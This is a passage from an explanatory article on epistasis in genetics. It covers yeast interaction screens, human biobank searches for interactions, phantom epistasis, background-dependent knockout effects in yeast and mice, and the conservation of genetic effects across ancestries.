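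The difficulty is greatest where most genotypes show no activity. In one dataset on how an antibody binds to influenza B, 99.9 per cent of the 65,536 genotypes were at the lower bound. Adding the curve raised the share of variance explained by single effects from 1 to 97 per cent. Park and colleagues infer that each mutation improves binding by a fixed amount, usually too little for the assay to detect. Dupic and colleagues think that several mutations may do nothing until they occur together, because binding requires several points of contact. The two accounts differ mainly below the limit of detection, where the experiment provides no measurements, so a more sensitive assay would help to decide between them.

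### Many interactions that resemble a curve

Michael Desai, one of the authors of the reply, has also worked on a rival explanation of diminishing returns, in which many specific interactions combine to produce the trend. Reddy and Desai give a simple version of the argument. Suppose that fitness depends on a large number of interactions, each of which raises or lowers it by one unit, and that ȳ is the average fitness of all possible genotypes. An organism with N₊ helpful interactions and N₋ harmful ones has a fitness of y = ȳ + N₊ − N₋. A mutation at a locus that takes part in a fraction v of the interactions reverses, on average, that fraction of each kind. Its effect is therefore

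s = −2vN₊ + 2vN₋ = −2v(y − ȳ)

Suppose an organism has 100 interactions, each of which raises or lowers fitness by 1, and a mutation reverses a tenth of them at random (v = 0.1). If 50 are helpful and 50 harmful, the mutation doesn't change fitness on average. In a fitter organism with 70 helpful interactions and 30 harmful ones, it reverses an average of seven helpful ones and three harmful ones, so fitness falls by 14 and rises by 6, a net loss of 8. Random mutations do more harm in fitter organisms because there are more helpful interactions to disrupt.

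This explanation also covers harmful mutations. If a mutation also has a fixed effect of +10, its total effect falls from +10 in the first organism to +2 in the second. If its fixed effect is −5, its total effect falls from −5 to −13, so it becomes more harmful. The argument holds only if there are many independent interactions and the fixed effects of the interacting loci are not too large.

The theory also predicts that the variance of individual strains around the trend should be proportional to v(1 − v), so mutations with steeper trends should usually show more scatter. A curve acting on one hidden trait would produce a different pattern. Reddy and Desai tested the theory's prediction against measurements of 91 mutations in about 145 yeast strains. It accounted for 42 per cent of the differences in scatter between mutations, which is moderate support.

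Bakerlee, Nguyen Ba and colleagues (2022), in *Idiosyncratic epistasis leads to global fitness-correlated trends*, tested the idea more directly. They tried to make all 1,024 combinations of ten mutations, each in a different yeast gene. They obtained 875 and measured their fitness in six environments, both as haploids and as diploids. For each mutation, they plotted the fitness of strains with it against the fitness of otherwise identical strains without it. A slope of 1 means the mutation's effect does not depend on the fitness of the background. About 44 per cent of the slopes differed substantially from 1.

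A mutation in the gene *RHO5*, for example, had a slope of 0.76 at 37°C. Bakerlee and colleagues divided the strains by which versions of two other genes, *WHI2* and *AKL1*, they carried. Within each group the slope was close to 1. The overall trend appeared because the groups differed both in average fitness and in the effect of the *RHO5* mutation. Across all the mutations and conditions, an average of four specific interactions, mostly between pairs of genes, was enough to reproduce the slope.

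These results show that a smooth trend is not enough evidence for a single curve. They do not rule out curves elsewhere, and Bakerlee and colleagues say that a curve and specific interactions may operate together. In some of their cases the trend persisted after they removed many interactions, though they attribute most of these cases to measurement error. They also chose mutations from across the genome, whereas the strongest evidence for a curve comes from mutations within one protein, where folding and binding provide a plausible hidden scale.

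There may be a few hidden traits instead of one. Udekwu and Marx (2026), in *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, discuss evolved yeast strains whose growth in new environments was fairly predictable, apparently because their mutations affected only a few underlying traits. A second hidden trait makes the model much more flexible. In the limiting-pathway model of Zuk and colleagues, for example, a trait equals the lower of two inputs. If the inputs start at 3 and 6, a mutation that adds 2 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second raises the trait from 3 to 5. If another mutation has already raised the first input to 6, the same mutation lowers the trait from 6 to 5. This is sign epistasis, even though the mutations' effects on each input are additive. Each further hidden trait makes the model harder to refute and brings it closer to a full list of interactions.

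### Effects that still depend on context

Even if one curve explains every interaction, the measured effect of a mutation still depends on its background. In Park and colleagues' model, a mutation that adds 2.3 to φ always multiplies the ratio of working to non-working molecules by ten. The change in the working fraction varies widely:

| Working molecules without the mutation | Working molecules with it | Measured effect (percentage points) |
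|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | +8 |
| 50% | 91% | +41 |
| 99% | 99.9% | +0.9 |

A biochemist who tested the mutation only in the third protein might conclude that it does almost nothing. Researchers face the same choice of scale when they decide whether to record a language model's output as a probability or as the raw score from which it is computed.

In *Interactions with polygenic background impact quantitative traits in the UK Biobank*, Ferreira, Hu and colleagues (2025) correct for such curves before looking for interactions in human data. They note that geneticists disagree about whether interactions created by a scale are "real". For a patient or a plant breeder, the change in the measured trait is real on either view. A single curve is useful because all an investigator needs to know about the background is its value of φ. Two proteins with different sequences but the same φ should respond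 identically to the same mutation. If the trend instead comes from many specific interactions, backgrounds of equal fitness should respond alike only on average.

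## How much interaction direct searches find

A fitted curve can summarise interactions without identifying the genes involved. Other researchers search for specific interactions, and the number they find depends heavily on the kind of genetic change they study. In yeast, where they can disable genes deliberately, they have found about 900,000 interactions between pairs of genes. Recent large searches among natural human variants have found between 16 and 535 interactions, depending on the method and the threshold.

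### Disabling two genes at a time

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, but only about 1,000 are essential, meaning the cell dies if it loses any one of them. A cell may survive losing either of two nonessential genes but die if it loses both, which geneticists call synthetic lethality.

Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, tested most of the possible gene pairs. An automated system crossed a strain carrying one mutation with thousands of strains that each carried another, then selected the offspring with both. For most genes the mutation was a complete deletion. For essential genes, the researchers used versions that work only partly at the experiment's temperature. They used colony size as a measure of fitness.

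If f1 and f2 are the fitnesses of the two single mutants, relative to 1 for the ordinary strain, and f12 is the fitness of the double mutant, the interaction score is

ε = f12 − f1f2

If one mutation lowers fitness to 0.7 and another to 0.6, the expected fitness of the double mutant is 0.42. An actual value of 0.2 gives a score of −0.22, a negative interaction, and an actual value of 0.6 gives +0.18, a positive one. Two deletions that are harmless alone but lethal together score −1.

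The multiplicative expectation is a choice of scale. If fitness losses were added instead, the expected fitness for the same two mutations together would be 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3. A double mutant with that fitness has no interaction on the additive scale, but its multiplicative score is −0.12. That score is large enough for the intermediate threshold on the Boone Lab's data page for the study, which requires a score above 0.08 or below −0.08 and a P value below 0.05.

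Costanzo and colleagues tested about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes and identified about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. These are 2.4 and 1.5 per cent of the pairs, so about 96 per cent showed no interaction. But each gene has thousands of possible partners, so genes still averaged more than 300 interactions each. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as nonessential genes.

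The negative interactions in particular are unlikely to be mostly noise. When the researchers ran 40 of the screens five times each, those that recurred most often were also the most likely to link genes in the same biological process. Genes in one pathway or protein complex also tend to have similar sets of interactions, which helps biologists work out what an unfamiliar gene does. Positive interactions were less informative about function.

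### Three genes at a time

Yeast has about 18 million possible pairs of genes but 36 billion possible triples, far too many to build. Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, therefore took a sample. They chose 151 pairs of genes to cover a range of pairwise interactions, added 31 more for comparison, and crossed these double mutants with 1,182 strains that together represented the rest of the genome. Their score subtracts everything that the single mutants and pairs predict:

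τ = f123 − f1f2f3 − ε12f3 − ε13f2 − ε23f1

A search of 195,666 triple mutants found negative three-way interactions in 3,196 of them, or 1.6 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for pairwise interactions among the double mutants in the same experiment. The search covered only negative interactions, which could be measured more accurately. About two thirds of the three-way interactions made an existing pairwise interaction worse, and the rest appeared where the experiment had found no pairwise interaction. Three-way interactions were typically about 25 per cent weaker than pairwise ones.

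There are about 2,000 times as many gene triples as pairs, so even a slightly lower rate of interaction among triples implies a huge total. Kuzmin and colleagues estimated that yeast has about 100 million negative three-way interactions, roughly 100 times the number of negative pairwise ones. They extrapolated this figure from the 151 chosen pairs. Detailed checks on one pair suggested that about 20 per cent of the reported interactions were false and that the screen had missed about 40 per cent of the real ones.

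The choice of scale matters more for three genes than for two. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, point out that the yeast scores use multiplication to predict fitness but subtraction to measure departures from the prediction. This mismatch can change the size of a two-gene interaction but never its sign, while for three genes it can change both.

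Suppose three mutations are harmless on their own, any two of them halve fitness, and all three together reduce it to 0.1. Each pairwise score is −0.5, so the formula for τ predicts a triple-mutant fitness of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is impossible. The actual fitness is 0.6 higher than this, so τ is +0.6, a strong positive interaction. If the pairwise effects are multiplied instead, the predicted fitness is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The actual fitness is slightly lower, so the interaction is negative.

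Chitra and colleagues used a consistently multiplicative scale to rescore 7,957 three-way interactions from two studies by Kuzmin's group, and 12 per cent changed sign. They also found nearly 500 negative interactions that the original studies had not reported. The correction therefore has more effect on which triples count as interacting than on the conclusion that many do.

### One human variant against the rest of the genome

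Researchers who study people cannot create the genetic combinations they need. They have to rely on those that occur naturally and separate their effects from those of the rest of the genome and the environment. They also have to search a huge number of possible pairs, which is the same problem that makes interactions hard to include in polygenic scores.

In *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis*, Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of tests by testing one variant's interactions with all the others at once. Their model divides the variance of a trait into an additive part, a part due to all interactions between that variant and the rest of the genome, and a remainder. It can therefore detect many weak interactions involving the same variant together, even if none would be detectable separately.

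They analysed 53 traits in 291,273 unrelated UK Biobank participants, using 15,601 variants already associated with the traits. With a threshold of about one in a billion for each P value, they found 21 signals. After they had removed the additive effects of all the measured variants near each chosen one, 16 remained, affecting 12 traits. In these 16 cases, the interactions accounted for between 0.32 and 1.38 per cent of the trait's variance. Four of them show how poorly a variant's own effect predicts the size of its interactions:

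| Trait | Nearest gene | Variance from the variant's own effect | Variance from its interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipoprotein(a) | *SLC22A1* | 0.03% | 1.38% |
| Testosterone | *ATP5J2-PTCD1* | 0.02% | 0.77% |
| Urate | *RNF115* | 0.07% | 0.32% |
| Triglycerides | *ZPR1* | 1.53% | 0.91% |

On average, the interaction variance was about 12 times the variance from the variant's own effect. These estimates are probably somewhat too high, because signals that pass a strict threshold tend to be ones that chance has exaggerated. But the signals themselves are fairly reliable, since all five that Fu and colleagues could test in All of Us, an American health database, appeared there too. A single curve is unlikely to explain most of them, because it would produce the strongest interactions at variants with large effects of their own.

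The test shows that a variant's effect depends on the genetic background, but usually not which part of the background matters. Fu and colleagues found that interactions between a well-known variant in the gene *PNPLA3* and the whole genome accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the variance in the liver enzyme alanine aminotransferase. The variant's interactions with two specific partners that they tested accounted for less than a hundredth of that.

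### A variant and a polygenic score

Ferreira and colleagues used a polygenic score to represent the background. For each variant, they fitted

y = α + βx + γP + δxP

where y is the trait, x is the number of copies of the variant and P is the person's polygenic score. If δ is zero, the variant has the same effect at every score. If δ is positive, its effect increases with the score.

A curved relationship between the score and the trait could make δ differ from zero even if no particular genes interact, so they tried to remove the curve. They first replaced the trait values with normally distributed values in the same rank order. They then sorted people by score, split them into groups, mostly of 1,000, and averaged the trait in each group. They replaced each person's score with the trait value these averages predicted for it, which made the relationship between score and trait a straight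 line. They also subtracted the score's contribution from the trait before testing for interactions. In 72 simulated datasets without specific interactions, some with S-shaped curves, the method gave no more false positives than expected.

Ferreira and colleagues applied this to 97 traits in about 344,000 UK Biobank participants and found 144 interactions between a variant and a score, affecting 52 traits. With a stricter threshold adjusted for the number of traits, 81 remained. They then tested the variants from these interactions against every other variant in the genome and found 38 interactions between pairs of common variants, of which only six were already known.

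One known pair affects alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme in the blood. A variant near the *ABO* gene indicates whether a person has type A blood, and another in *FUT2* determines whether they release blood-group molecules into their body fluids. Biologists think that in people who release them, red blood cells of groups A and AB bind the intestinal form of the enzyme and so clear it from the blood faster. People who do not release these molecules have about 80 per cent less of the intestinal form in their blood, and their blood group affects its level less.

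Only five of Fu and colleagues' 16 signals appeared among the 144. Some disagreement is expected because the two methods test for different patterns. Ferreira and colleagues' test works best when a variant strengthens or weakens many other effects by a similar proportion. Fu and colleagues assume that a variant's interactions have no consistent relationship to the other variants' own effects. They also include interaction partners on the same chromosome, which Ferreira and colleagues exclude.

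A narrower search with a looser threshold found more interactions. In *Epistatic contributions to human traits via transcription factor mechanisms*, Roskams-Hieter, Labayle and colleagues (2025) looked for interactions between variants that alter where nine hormone-related proteins bind to DNA and variants that alter the supply of those proteins or their hormones. They reported 535 pairwise interactions across 768 traits, accepting that up to about 5 per cent of those for each trait might be false. In nearly a third of these, the same binding site also interacted with a different partner for the same trait. This evidence came from the same UK Biobank data, so it is weaker support than replication in new participants.

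### Phantom epistasis

Searches among natural variants can mistake an additive effect for an interaction if the variant responsible is missing from the data. Suppose an allele that nobody has measured adds 1 to a trait, and that it occurs only on chromosomes that carry two measured alleles:

| First measured allele | Second measured allele | Unmeasured allele | Trait value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Absent | 0 |
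| Present | Absent | Absent | 0 |
| Absent | Present | Absent | 0 |
| Present | Present | Present | 1 |

An investigator who sees only the two measured alleles will calculate e = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. These are the same numbers as for the bacteria that need two enzymes to digest a sugar, but here the measured alleles have no effect. Geneticists call this phantom epistasis. If only half the chromosomes with both measured alleles carried the unmeasured allele, e would still be 0.5.

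The best-known case began in 2014 with Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues' *Detection and replication of epistasis influencing transcription in humans*, which examined the activity of 7,339 genes in 846 people and reported 30 interactions that also appeared in two other datasets. Its data covered about 530,000 genetic variants and left many others unmeasured.

Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Another explanation for apparent epistasis*, sequenced the whole genomes of 450 other people. Many of the interactions appeared again, but in each case a single third variant accounted for the entire effect. Replication in the original study had not ruled out this explanation, because the same unmeasured variants had similar correlations with the measured ones in each group of people.

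In 2021, all but one of the authors retracted the 2014 paper. The senior author explained that new work had left the original interpretation "no longer fully valid" (Retraction Watch, *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics*, 2021). The problem affects other tests too. *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)* (de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro, 2019) uses a model with two measured loci and one causal locus to show how phantom epistasis arises when the genetics are purely additive. According to the review *Emerging issues in genomic selection*, tests that should wrongly reject an additive model 5 per cent of the time can do so more than 28 per cent of the time under these conditions. Larger samples make the problem worse because they reduce random error but not the misleading correlation.

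Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025), in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*, explain the correlation by tracing how people inherit stretches of DNA. A new mutation arises on one chromosome and passes to its descendants. If that chromosome already carries both measured alleles, the new mutation will almost always occur alongside the pair, at least until recombination separates them. Phantom epistasis can also arise if the hidden mutation occurs mainly on chromosomes that carry only one of the measured alleles, or neither.

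Their software looks for such groups of descendants in family trees of DNA reconstructed from public genome sequences. It then calculates how large an effect an unmeasured variant would need to create the reported interaction. They tried it on 12 of the 2014 interactions, all between loci close together on a chromosome. In the main test, an effect of only 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations would have been enough, so the method could not rule out phantom epistasis for any of them. In simulations, it distinguished real interactions from phantom ones well at distances of about 500,000 DNA letters if the variants were not too rare.

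A low figure does not prove that an interaction is false. If a hidden variant and a real interaction predict almost the same trait values, the data cannot separate them. As a precaution, researchers usually ignore pairs of variants that lie close together, but this also discards any real interactions between them.

Because of the same problem, some of Fu and colleagues' signals are less secure than others. They found interactions with other variants on the same chromosome at five of the 16 loci, and with variants on different chromosomes at 12. They argue that nearby pairs are unlikely to be artefacts because the paired variants are almost uncorrelated, but a phantom interaction can still arise if a third variant is correlated with the combination. They did exclude each variant's immediate neighbourhood, and their method gave reliable results in simulations with unmeasured causal variants.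 Still, the interactions between chromosomes are better evidence, because a hidden variant is much less likely to be correlated with a combination of variants on different chromosomes.

### Why yeast screens find so much more

Yeast screens largely avoid phantom epistasis because researchers introduce mutations into strains that are otherwise nearly identical. But false positives in human data can't explain why human searches find fewer interactions, since they would raise the number found. The possible reasons are that natural variants have weaker effects, that the relevant combinations are rare, that human studies lack statistical power, or that the interactions do not exist.

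Even within yeast, there is evidence that weaker mutations show fewer interactions. Costanzo and colleagues also tested mutations that only reduce the amount of messenger RNA from an essential gene. Just 25 per cent of these lowered fitness by more than 5 per cent, and most showed fewer interactions than the temperature-sensitive mutations. Kuzmin and colleagues likewise found more interactions in strains with larger fitness defects. The species and scoring method were the same throughout, so mutation strength probably accounts for much of the difference.

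Of the 144 interactions that Ferreira and colleagues found in people, 33 involved variants that alter a protein or are closely correlated with one that does, more than expected by chance. But the size of a variant's own effect does not reliably predict whether it interacts. Of the 144, 38 involved variants with no detectable effect of their own on the trait, which can happen when effects in different genetic backgrounds cancel out.

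The rarity of some combinations is a more basic obstacle. The human alleles most like a yeast deletion are those that disable a gene, and selection tends to keep the harmful ones rare. If two unlinked alleles each have a frequency of 0.1 per cent, about one person in 500 carries each one, and only about one of Fu and colleagues' 291,273 participants would carry both. Even if that combination were as damaging as a synthetic lethal pair in yeast, no statistical method could detect its average effect. Yeast screens avoid this problem because researchers construct the double mutants.

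Human studies are short of power to detect interactions even between common variants. For two independent haploid loci, measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect requires 1/[p(1 − p)] times as many individuals, where p is the frequency of the allele at the second locus. This is 4 times as many if p is 0.5, 11 times if 0.1 and 101 times if 0.01. Roskams-Hieter and colleagues make the similar point that, for human genotypes, an interaction twice as large as a single effect is at best equally easy to detect, and only when genotype frequencies are favourable. If the interaction is one tenth the size of the single effect, the required sample increases by a further factor of 100.

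The studies also use very different significance thresholds. With 23 million tests, more than a million yeast pairs would have P values below 0.05 by chance, so the screen relies heavily on its additional requirement that the interaction be large. Fu and colleagues use a threshold of about one in a billion, and their count would rise if they relaxed it. The yeast figure of 900,000 counts pairs, while the human figure of 16 counts variants whose interactions with the whole genome are jointly detectable.

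Fu and colleagues tested about 300 variants per trait on average, with at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a variant whose interactions account for 0.5 per cent of the trait's variance. Hivert and colleagues' central estimate of interaction variance was 5.5 per cent of the trait variance, although it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. If that amount were spread evenly over 300 variants, each would account for about 0.02 per cent, or up to 0.04 per cent if all their partners were also among the 300. Fu and colleagues would have detected almost none of these variants. Their result rules out there being many large interaction effects among the variants they tested, but not a much larger number of small ones.

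Crosses between yeast strains test natural variants at frequencies that make interactions easier to detect. *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait in Yeast* (Taylor and Ehrenreich, 2014) traced an unusual colony shape to a combination of alleles at five loci. Most of the variants already existed in the parent strains, though one was a new mutation. About one offspring in 32 inherits all five alleles in a cross where each has a frequency of one half, compared with one in 100,000 in a population where each has a frequency of 0.1. Searches can therefore find appreciable interaction among natural variants when the combinations are common enough, although pairwise interactions mattered much less than additive effects in the yeast cross described earlier.

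Five signals that appeared in a second database, and pairs such as *ABO* and *FUT2* that have a plausible biological mechanism, show that interactions also occur in people. It is harder to rule out that interactions are rare for traits such as height, for which Ferreira and colleagues found few or none, even though many variants affect these traits. They found more for simpler traits, such as blood levels of proteins and fats. They suggest that a trait like height combines many such molecular traits, so each interaction involves only a small part of the polygenic score and their test is unlikely to detect it. Their simulations confirm that the test is weak in this situation, but it would also find few interactions if few existed.

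## Whether a gene's effect holds in another genetic background

The yeast screens used nearly identical strains, so they show little about what the same mutations would do in other strains. To find out, researchers have to put the same mutation into several genomes. In yeast and mice, the effect of disabling a gene can change greatly from one strain to another. In people, common variants seem to have much the same average effect whether the stretch of DNA carrying them has African or European ancestry.

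### One deletion in two yeasts

For *Genotype to Phenotype* (2010), Dowell, Ryan and colleagues deleted about 5,100 genes, one at a time, in the yeast strain Σ1278b and compared the results with the same deletions in S288c, the standard reference strain. The two strains can mate and produce viable offspring, and their genomes differ about as much as those of two people. The researchers found that 894 genes were essential in both strains, 44 only in Σ1278b and 13 only in S288c.

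Of the 951 genes that at least one strain needs to survive, the other can live without 57, or 6 per cent. Those 57 are only about 1 per cent of all the genes deleted, so a biologist who assumed that each deletion would have the same outcome in both strains would seldom be wrong. But the researchers recorded only whether colonies lived or died, so the count excludes any deletion that slowed growth in only one strain.

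They then examined 18 genes whose loss killed Σ1278b but left S288c growing normally. For each, they crossed an S288c strain lacking the gene to a Σ1278b strain with the gene intact and looked at the offspring that inherited the deletion. If one other locus determined survival, half of these offspring would live. If survival required the S288c allele at each of k unlinked loci, the fraction would be (½)^k, and if any one of those alleles were enough, it would be 1 − (½)^k. With three loci, these fractions are one eighth and seven eighths. None of the 18 cases fitted a single locus. The two simplest, *SKI7* and *BEM1*, involved at least two, and the others were more complex. Searching for one partner gene, as in synthetic lethality, would have missed most of the explanation.

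The modifying alleles may have no visible effect until a gene is deleted. In a review of how crosses are used to find interactions, Ehrenreich (2017) notes that new mutations sometimes interact with "cryptic" variants that do not normally affect the trait. Mullis and colleagues (2018), in *The complex underpinnings of genetic background effects*, found many interactions of this general kind when they deleted seven genes that affect how cells package DNA. They crossed two yeast strains and measured the growth of 1,411 offspring, some with a deletion and some without, in ten conditions.

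Caudal and colleagues (2022), in *Loss-of-function mutation survey revealed that genes with background-dependent fitness are rare*, disrupted genes in 39 natural yeast isolates. For about one in seven of 4,469 genes, they predicted that disruption would affect fitness clearly differently in at least one isolate than in the reference strain. This proportion is much higher than the one Dowell and colleagues found, but the survey covered many more strains and included changes in growth as well as survival.

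### Knockout mice

Neuroscientists who study a disabled gene in mice usually try to keep the rest of the genome constant. *Mutant Mice and Neuroscience* (1997), a set of recommendations from a Banbury Conference on genetic background, explains that strains differ in unidentified modifier genes. Researchers can therefore attribute a difference between two experiments to the mutations only if the backgrounds match. This is good advice for comparing mutations, but a laboratory that follows it with a single strain cannot tell whether its result holds in any other.

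The effect of losing the gene *Hnf1a* in mice depends on the strain. The gene's human counterpart is involved in an inherited form of diabetes called MODY3. *A suppressor locus for MODY3-diabetes* reports that 129S2 mice with no working copy have normal blood sugar in the first week of life and develop high blood sugar later. When the researchers bred the same mutation into C57BL/6 mice, more than 95 per cent of the mutants died within a day of birth. In a third strain, BALB/c, most mutants died before weaning. The few survivors in these two strains had blood sugar about as high as that of the 129S2 mutants, so that part of the effect carried over. Still, a laboratory that studied only C57BL/6 mice would have described *Hnf1a* mainly as a gene that newborns need to survive.

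Sittig, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Background Limits Generalizability of Genotype-Phenotype Relationships*, tested a much wider range of backgrounds by crossing mice that had one disabled copy of either *Cacna1c* or *Tcf7l2* to about thirty inbred strains. About half the offspring in each cross inherited the disabled copy. Their genomes were otherwise almost identical, so the difference between offspring with and without the disabled copy is the effect of the mutation in that background.

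The effects varied in size and sometimes in direction. BioWorld's *Single mouse strain research strains credibility* reports that anxiety-driven behaviour, for example, increased in some strains and decreased in others. Abraham Palmer, the senior author, told BioWorld that there is "no such thing as saying this gene has this effect". The design may understate the variation, because all the offspring inherited half their genome from the same parent strain. An autism-linked mutation in another gene, *CHD8*, also produced very different physical and behavioural traits across 33 mouse strains, according to The Transmitter's *CHD8 mutation in 33 mouse strains yields range of traits*.

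An experiment in a single mouse strain estimates m + d, where m is a mutation's average effect over many strains and d is the difference between its effect in that strain and the average. Testing more mice from the same strain reduces the random error but leaves d unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that a mutation raises scores on an anxiety test by 2 points on average, and that the effect has a standard deviation of 3 points between strains. If the effects follow a normal distribution, scores will fall in about a quarter of strains. Suppose also that mice of the same genotype differ from one another with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that a laboratory can afford 300 mice, half of them with the mutation. The typical errors in its estimate of the average effect are then:

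| Design | Error from differences between mice | Error from differences between strains | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mice from one strain | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 mice from each of 30 strains | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A laboratory that uses one strain will usually report a precise result, with an error of 0.6, because it cannot detect the other 3.0 from its own data.

Whether a claim about a gene holds in other strains depends on how specific the claim is. "Gene X affects anxiety" is true if disabling the gene changes anxiety in at least one strain. "Gene X reduces anxiety" also specifies a direction, which would be wrong in many strains for a mutation like the one in the example. Palmer's remark goes a little too far, since an average effect is informative if researchers also report how much the effect varies and which strains they tested.

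### Common variants in people of mixed ancestry

A knockout is a drastic change, and ordinary alleles may depend less on their background. Le Rouzic examined this using two lines of chickens, one selected for high weight and the other for low weight over 54 generations. By the end, eight-week-old birds averaged about 1,650 grams in the heavy line and 150 grams in the light one. Weight had risen faster in the heavy line than it had fallen in the light one, which suggests that alleles have larger effects in heavier birds. Le Rouzic roughly estimated that an allele's effect would differ by a little over 10 per cent between these two extreme backgrounds. The estimate describes a general trend, so the effects of individual alleles could differ much more, and it assumes that interactions caused the two lines to change at different rates.

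Researchers can't breed a human variant into thirty different genomes, but migration and mixing between populations have placed the same variants in different genetic backgrounds. African Americans, for instance, typically inherit both African and European DNA segments, and the same allele may be on an African segment in one person and a European segment in another. Local ancestry is the ancestral origin of the segment at a given place in a person's genome.

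Hou, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Causal effects on complex traits are similar for common variants*, used this mixing to compare effects. Their model gives each variant two effects:

y = Σ(g_A β_A + g_E β_E) + other influences

where g_A and g_E are the numbers of copies a person carries on African and European segments, and β_A and β_E are the effects of one copy on each. They then estimated the correlation between β_A and β_E over the whole genome. Across 38 traits in 53,001 people, it was 0.95, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.93 to 0.97. Height was the only trait with a correlation significantly below 1, and even there it was 0.94.

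Comparisons between separate populations had given lower correlations. Hou and colleagues put the correlation at 0.50 between people of African and European ancestry in the UK Biobank, and at 0.85 between participants in Japanese and British databases. They attribute much of the gap to differences in environment and in how researchers define and measure traits, which matter less when the same people carry DNA segments of both ancestries.

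The result covers variants with a frequency above 0.5 per cent in both ancestries. Leaving out rarer variants can slightly lower the estimate, because the remaining variants are not equally correlated with them in both ancestries. In a simulation where effects were identical in both ancestries, the method gave 0.97 when the researchers kept only variants above 5 per cent. Because rarer variants were excluded, the study also provides little evidence about rare mutations that disable a gene.

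Hou and colleagues also showed how identical effects can appear to differ. They compared the estimated effects of 217 variant-trait associations on the two kinds of segment. Plotting one set of estimates against the other gave a slope of 0.82, whereas identical effects would give a slope of 1. The slope rose to 0.93 when they removed 24 associations with the amount of haemoglobin in red blood cells. Those 24 lie around a cluster of haemoglobin genes with several causal variants close together. The estimated effect of a measured variant there includes part of its neighbours' effects, and the size of that part depends on which variants people tend to inherit together.

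Evidence from molecular traits supports the same conclusion. *Quantitative trait loci mapping of gene expression and chromatin accessibility* (2026) applied the method to fibroblasts (skin-type cells) from 97 people in Costa Rica and Colombia, whose ancestry was mostly European or Latin American. It reports shared effects on how active genes are and how open the surrounding DNA is. The sample is small, and the analysis covers only variants near the gene or DNA region they influence.

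### Similar averages and different individuals

A correlation near 1 between the two kinds of segment does not mean that a variant has the same effect in every person. Aw, Mandla and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions*, compare two ways in which ancestry might change an effect. In their local model, the effect depends on the ancestry of the segment where the variant sits, as it would if the variant interacted with its neighbours. In their global model, it depends on the proportion a of the person's whole genome that is African:

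effect = (1 − a)β_E + aβ_A

Suppose a variant interacts with many others scattered across the genome, so that its effect rises linearly with a person's genome-wide African ancestry, from β_E = 1 at 0 per cent to β_A = 3 at 100 per cent. The effect is 1.4 in a person with 20 per cent African ancestry and 2.8 in a person with 90 per cent. In an admixed population, people with an African segment at this locus might have 81 per cent African ancestry on average, and those with a European segment 77 per cent. The average effects in the two groups are then 2.62 and 2.54, almost equal because both groups have nearly the same mixture of ancestry everywhere else.

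Aw and colleagues used the genomes of 9,324 admixed patients in Pennsylvania and found that the global model gives a correlation in effects of at least 0.989 between the two groups, even if the correlation between wholly African and wholly European genomes is only 0.2. Hou and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against strong interactions between neighbouring variants, but weak evidence about interactions with the rest of the genome. Aw and colleagues still accept that the simplest explanation is that individual effects are the same. Bogdan Pasaniuc is an author of both studies.

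A better test, which follows from their mathematics, is to apply a polygenic score built from European data only to the European segments of admixed people's genomes. The score's weights should be right for those segments if effects depend on local ancestry (the local model), but wrong if effects depend on the whole genome (the global model). With 80 per cent African ancestry and a correlation of 0.2 between the two populations' effects, the score's r² under the global model would be only 13 per cent of its value under the local model. With a correlation of 0.9 it would be 85 per cent, making the two models much harder to distinguish. Aw and colleagues warn that the test works cleanly only if researchers know the causal variants, and they usually know only nearby markers.

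Hu, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes*, also measured how well an existing score predicts traits from DNA segments of different ancestry. For 47 of 53 quantitative traits, they estimated a correlation of 0.98 ± 0.07 between genetic effects in UK Biobank participants of African and European ancestry. They conclude that interactions with other genes or the environment are not a major reason why scores for these traits transfer poorly within the United Kingdom. According to a University of Oxford summary, white blood cell count is among the few traits for which some variants may have different effects in different groups.

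If the estimate is right, genetic effects on most of these traits are unlikely to depend strongly on overall ancestry. But they may still depend on genotypes that vary among people of the same ancestry. The effect of the *ABO* variant on alkaline phosphatase, for example, depends on a person's *FUT2* genotype, which can differ within an ancestry group. If the relevant *FUT2* alleles were equally common in two populations, the *ABO* variant would have the same average effect in both, and a comparison by ancestry would not detect the interaction.

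### How scores lose accuracy when effects stay the same

A polygenic score can predict well in one population and badly in another even if every causal allele has the same effect in both. Most of the variants in a score are markers that tend to occur alongside a causal variant. The strength of this correlation, called linkage disequilibrium, depends on a population's history. The frequency of the causal allele also matters, because an allele that almost everyone or almost no one carries cannot explain much of the variation in a trait.

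In a hypothetical case, a causal allele adds 1 unit to a trait in each of two populations. The allele contributes a genetic variance of 2p(1 − p), where p is its frequency, and a marker captures a share of that variance equal to the squared correlation between the marker and the causal allele.

| | Population used to build the score | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the causal allele | 1 | 1 |
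| Frequency of the causal allele | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Genetic variance at the locus | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Correlation between marker and causal allele | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Variance the marker captures | 0.405 | 0.045 |

The marker captures a ninth as much variance in the second population. An investigator who saw only the loss of accuracy might conclude that the gene works differently there.

Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, estimated how much of the loss comes from these two causes. Their formula is

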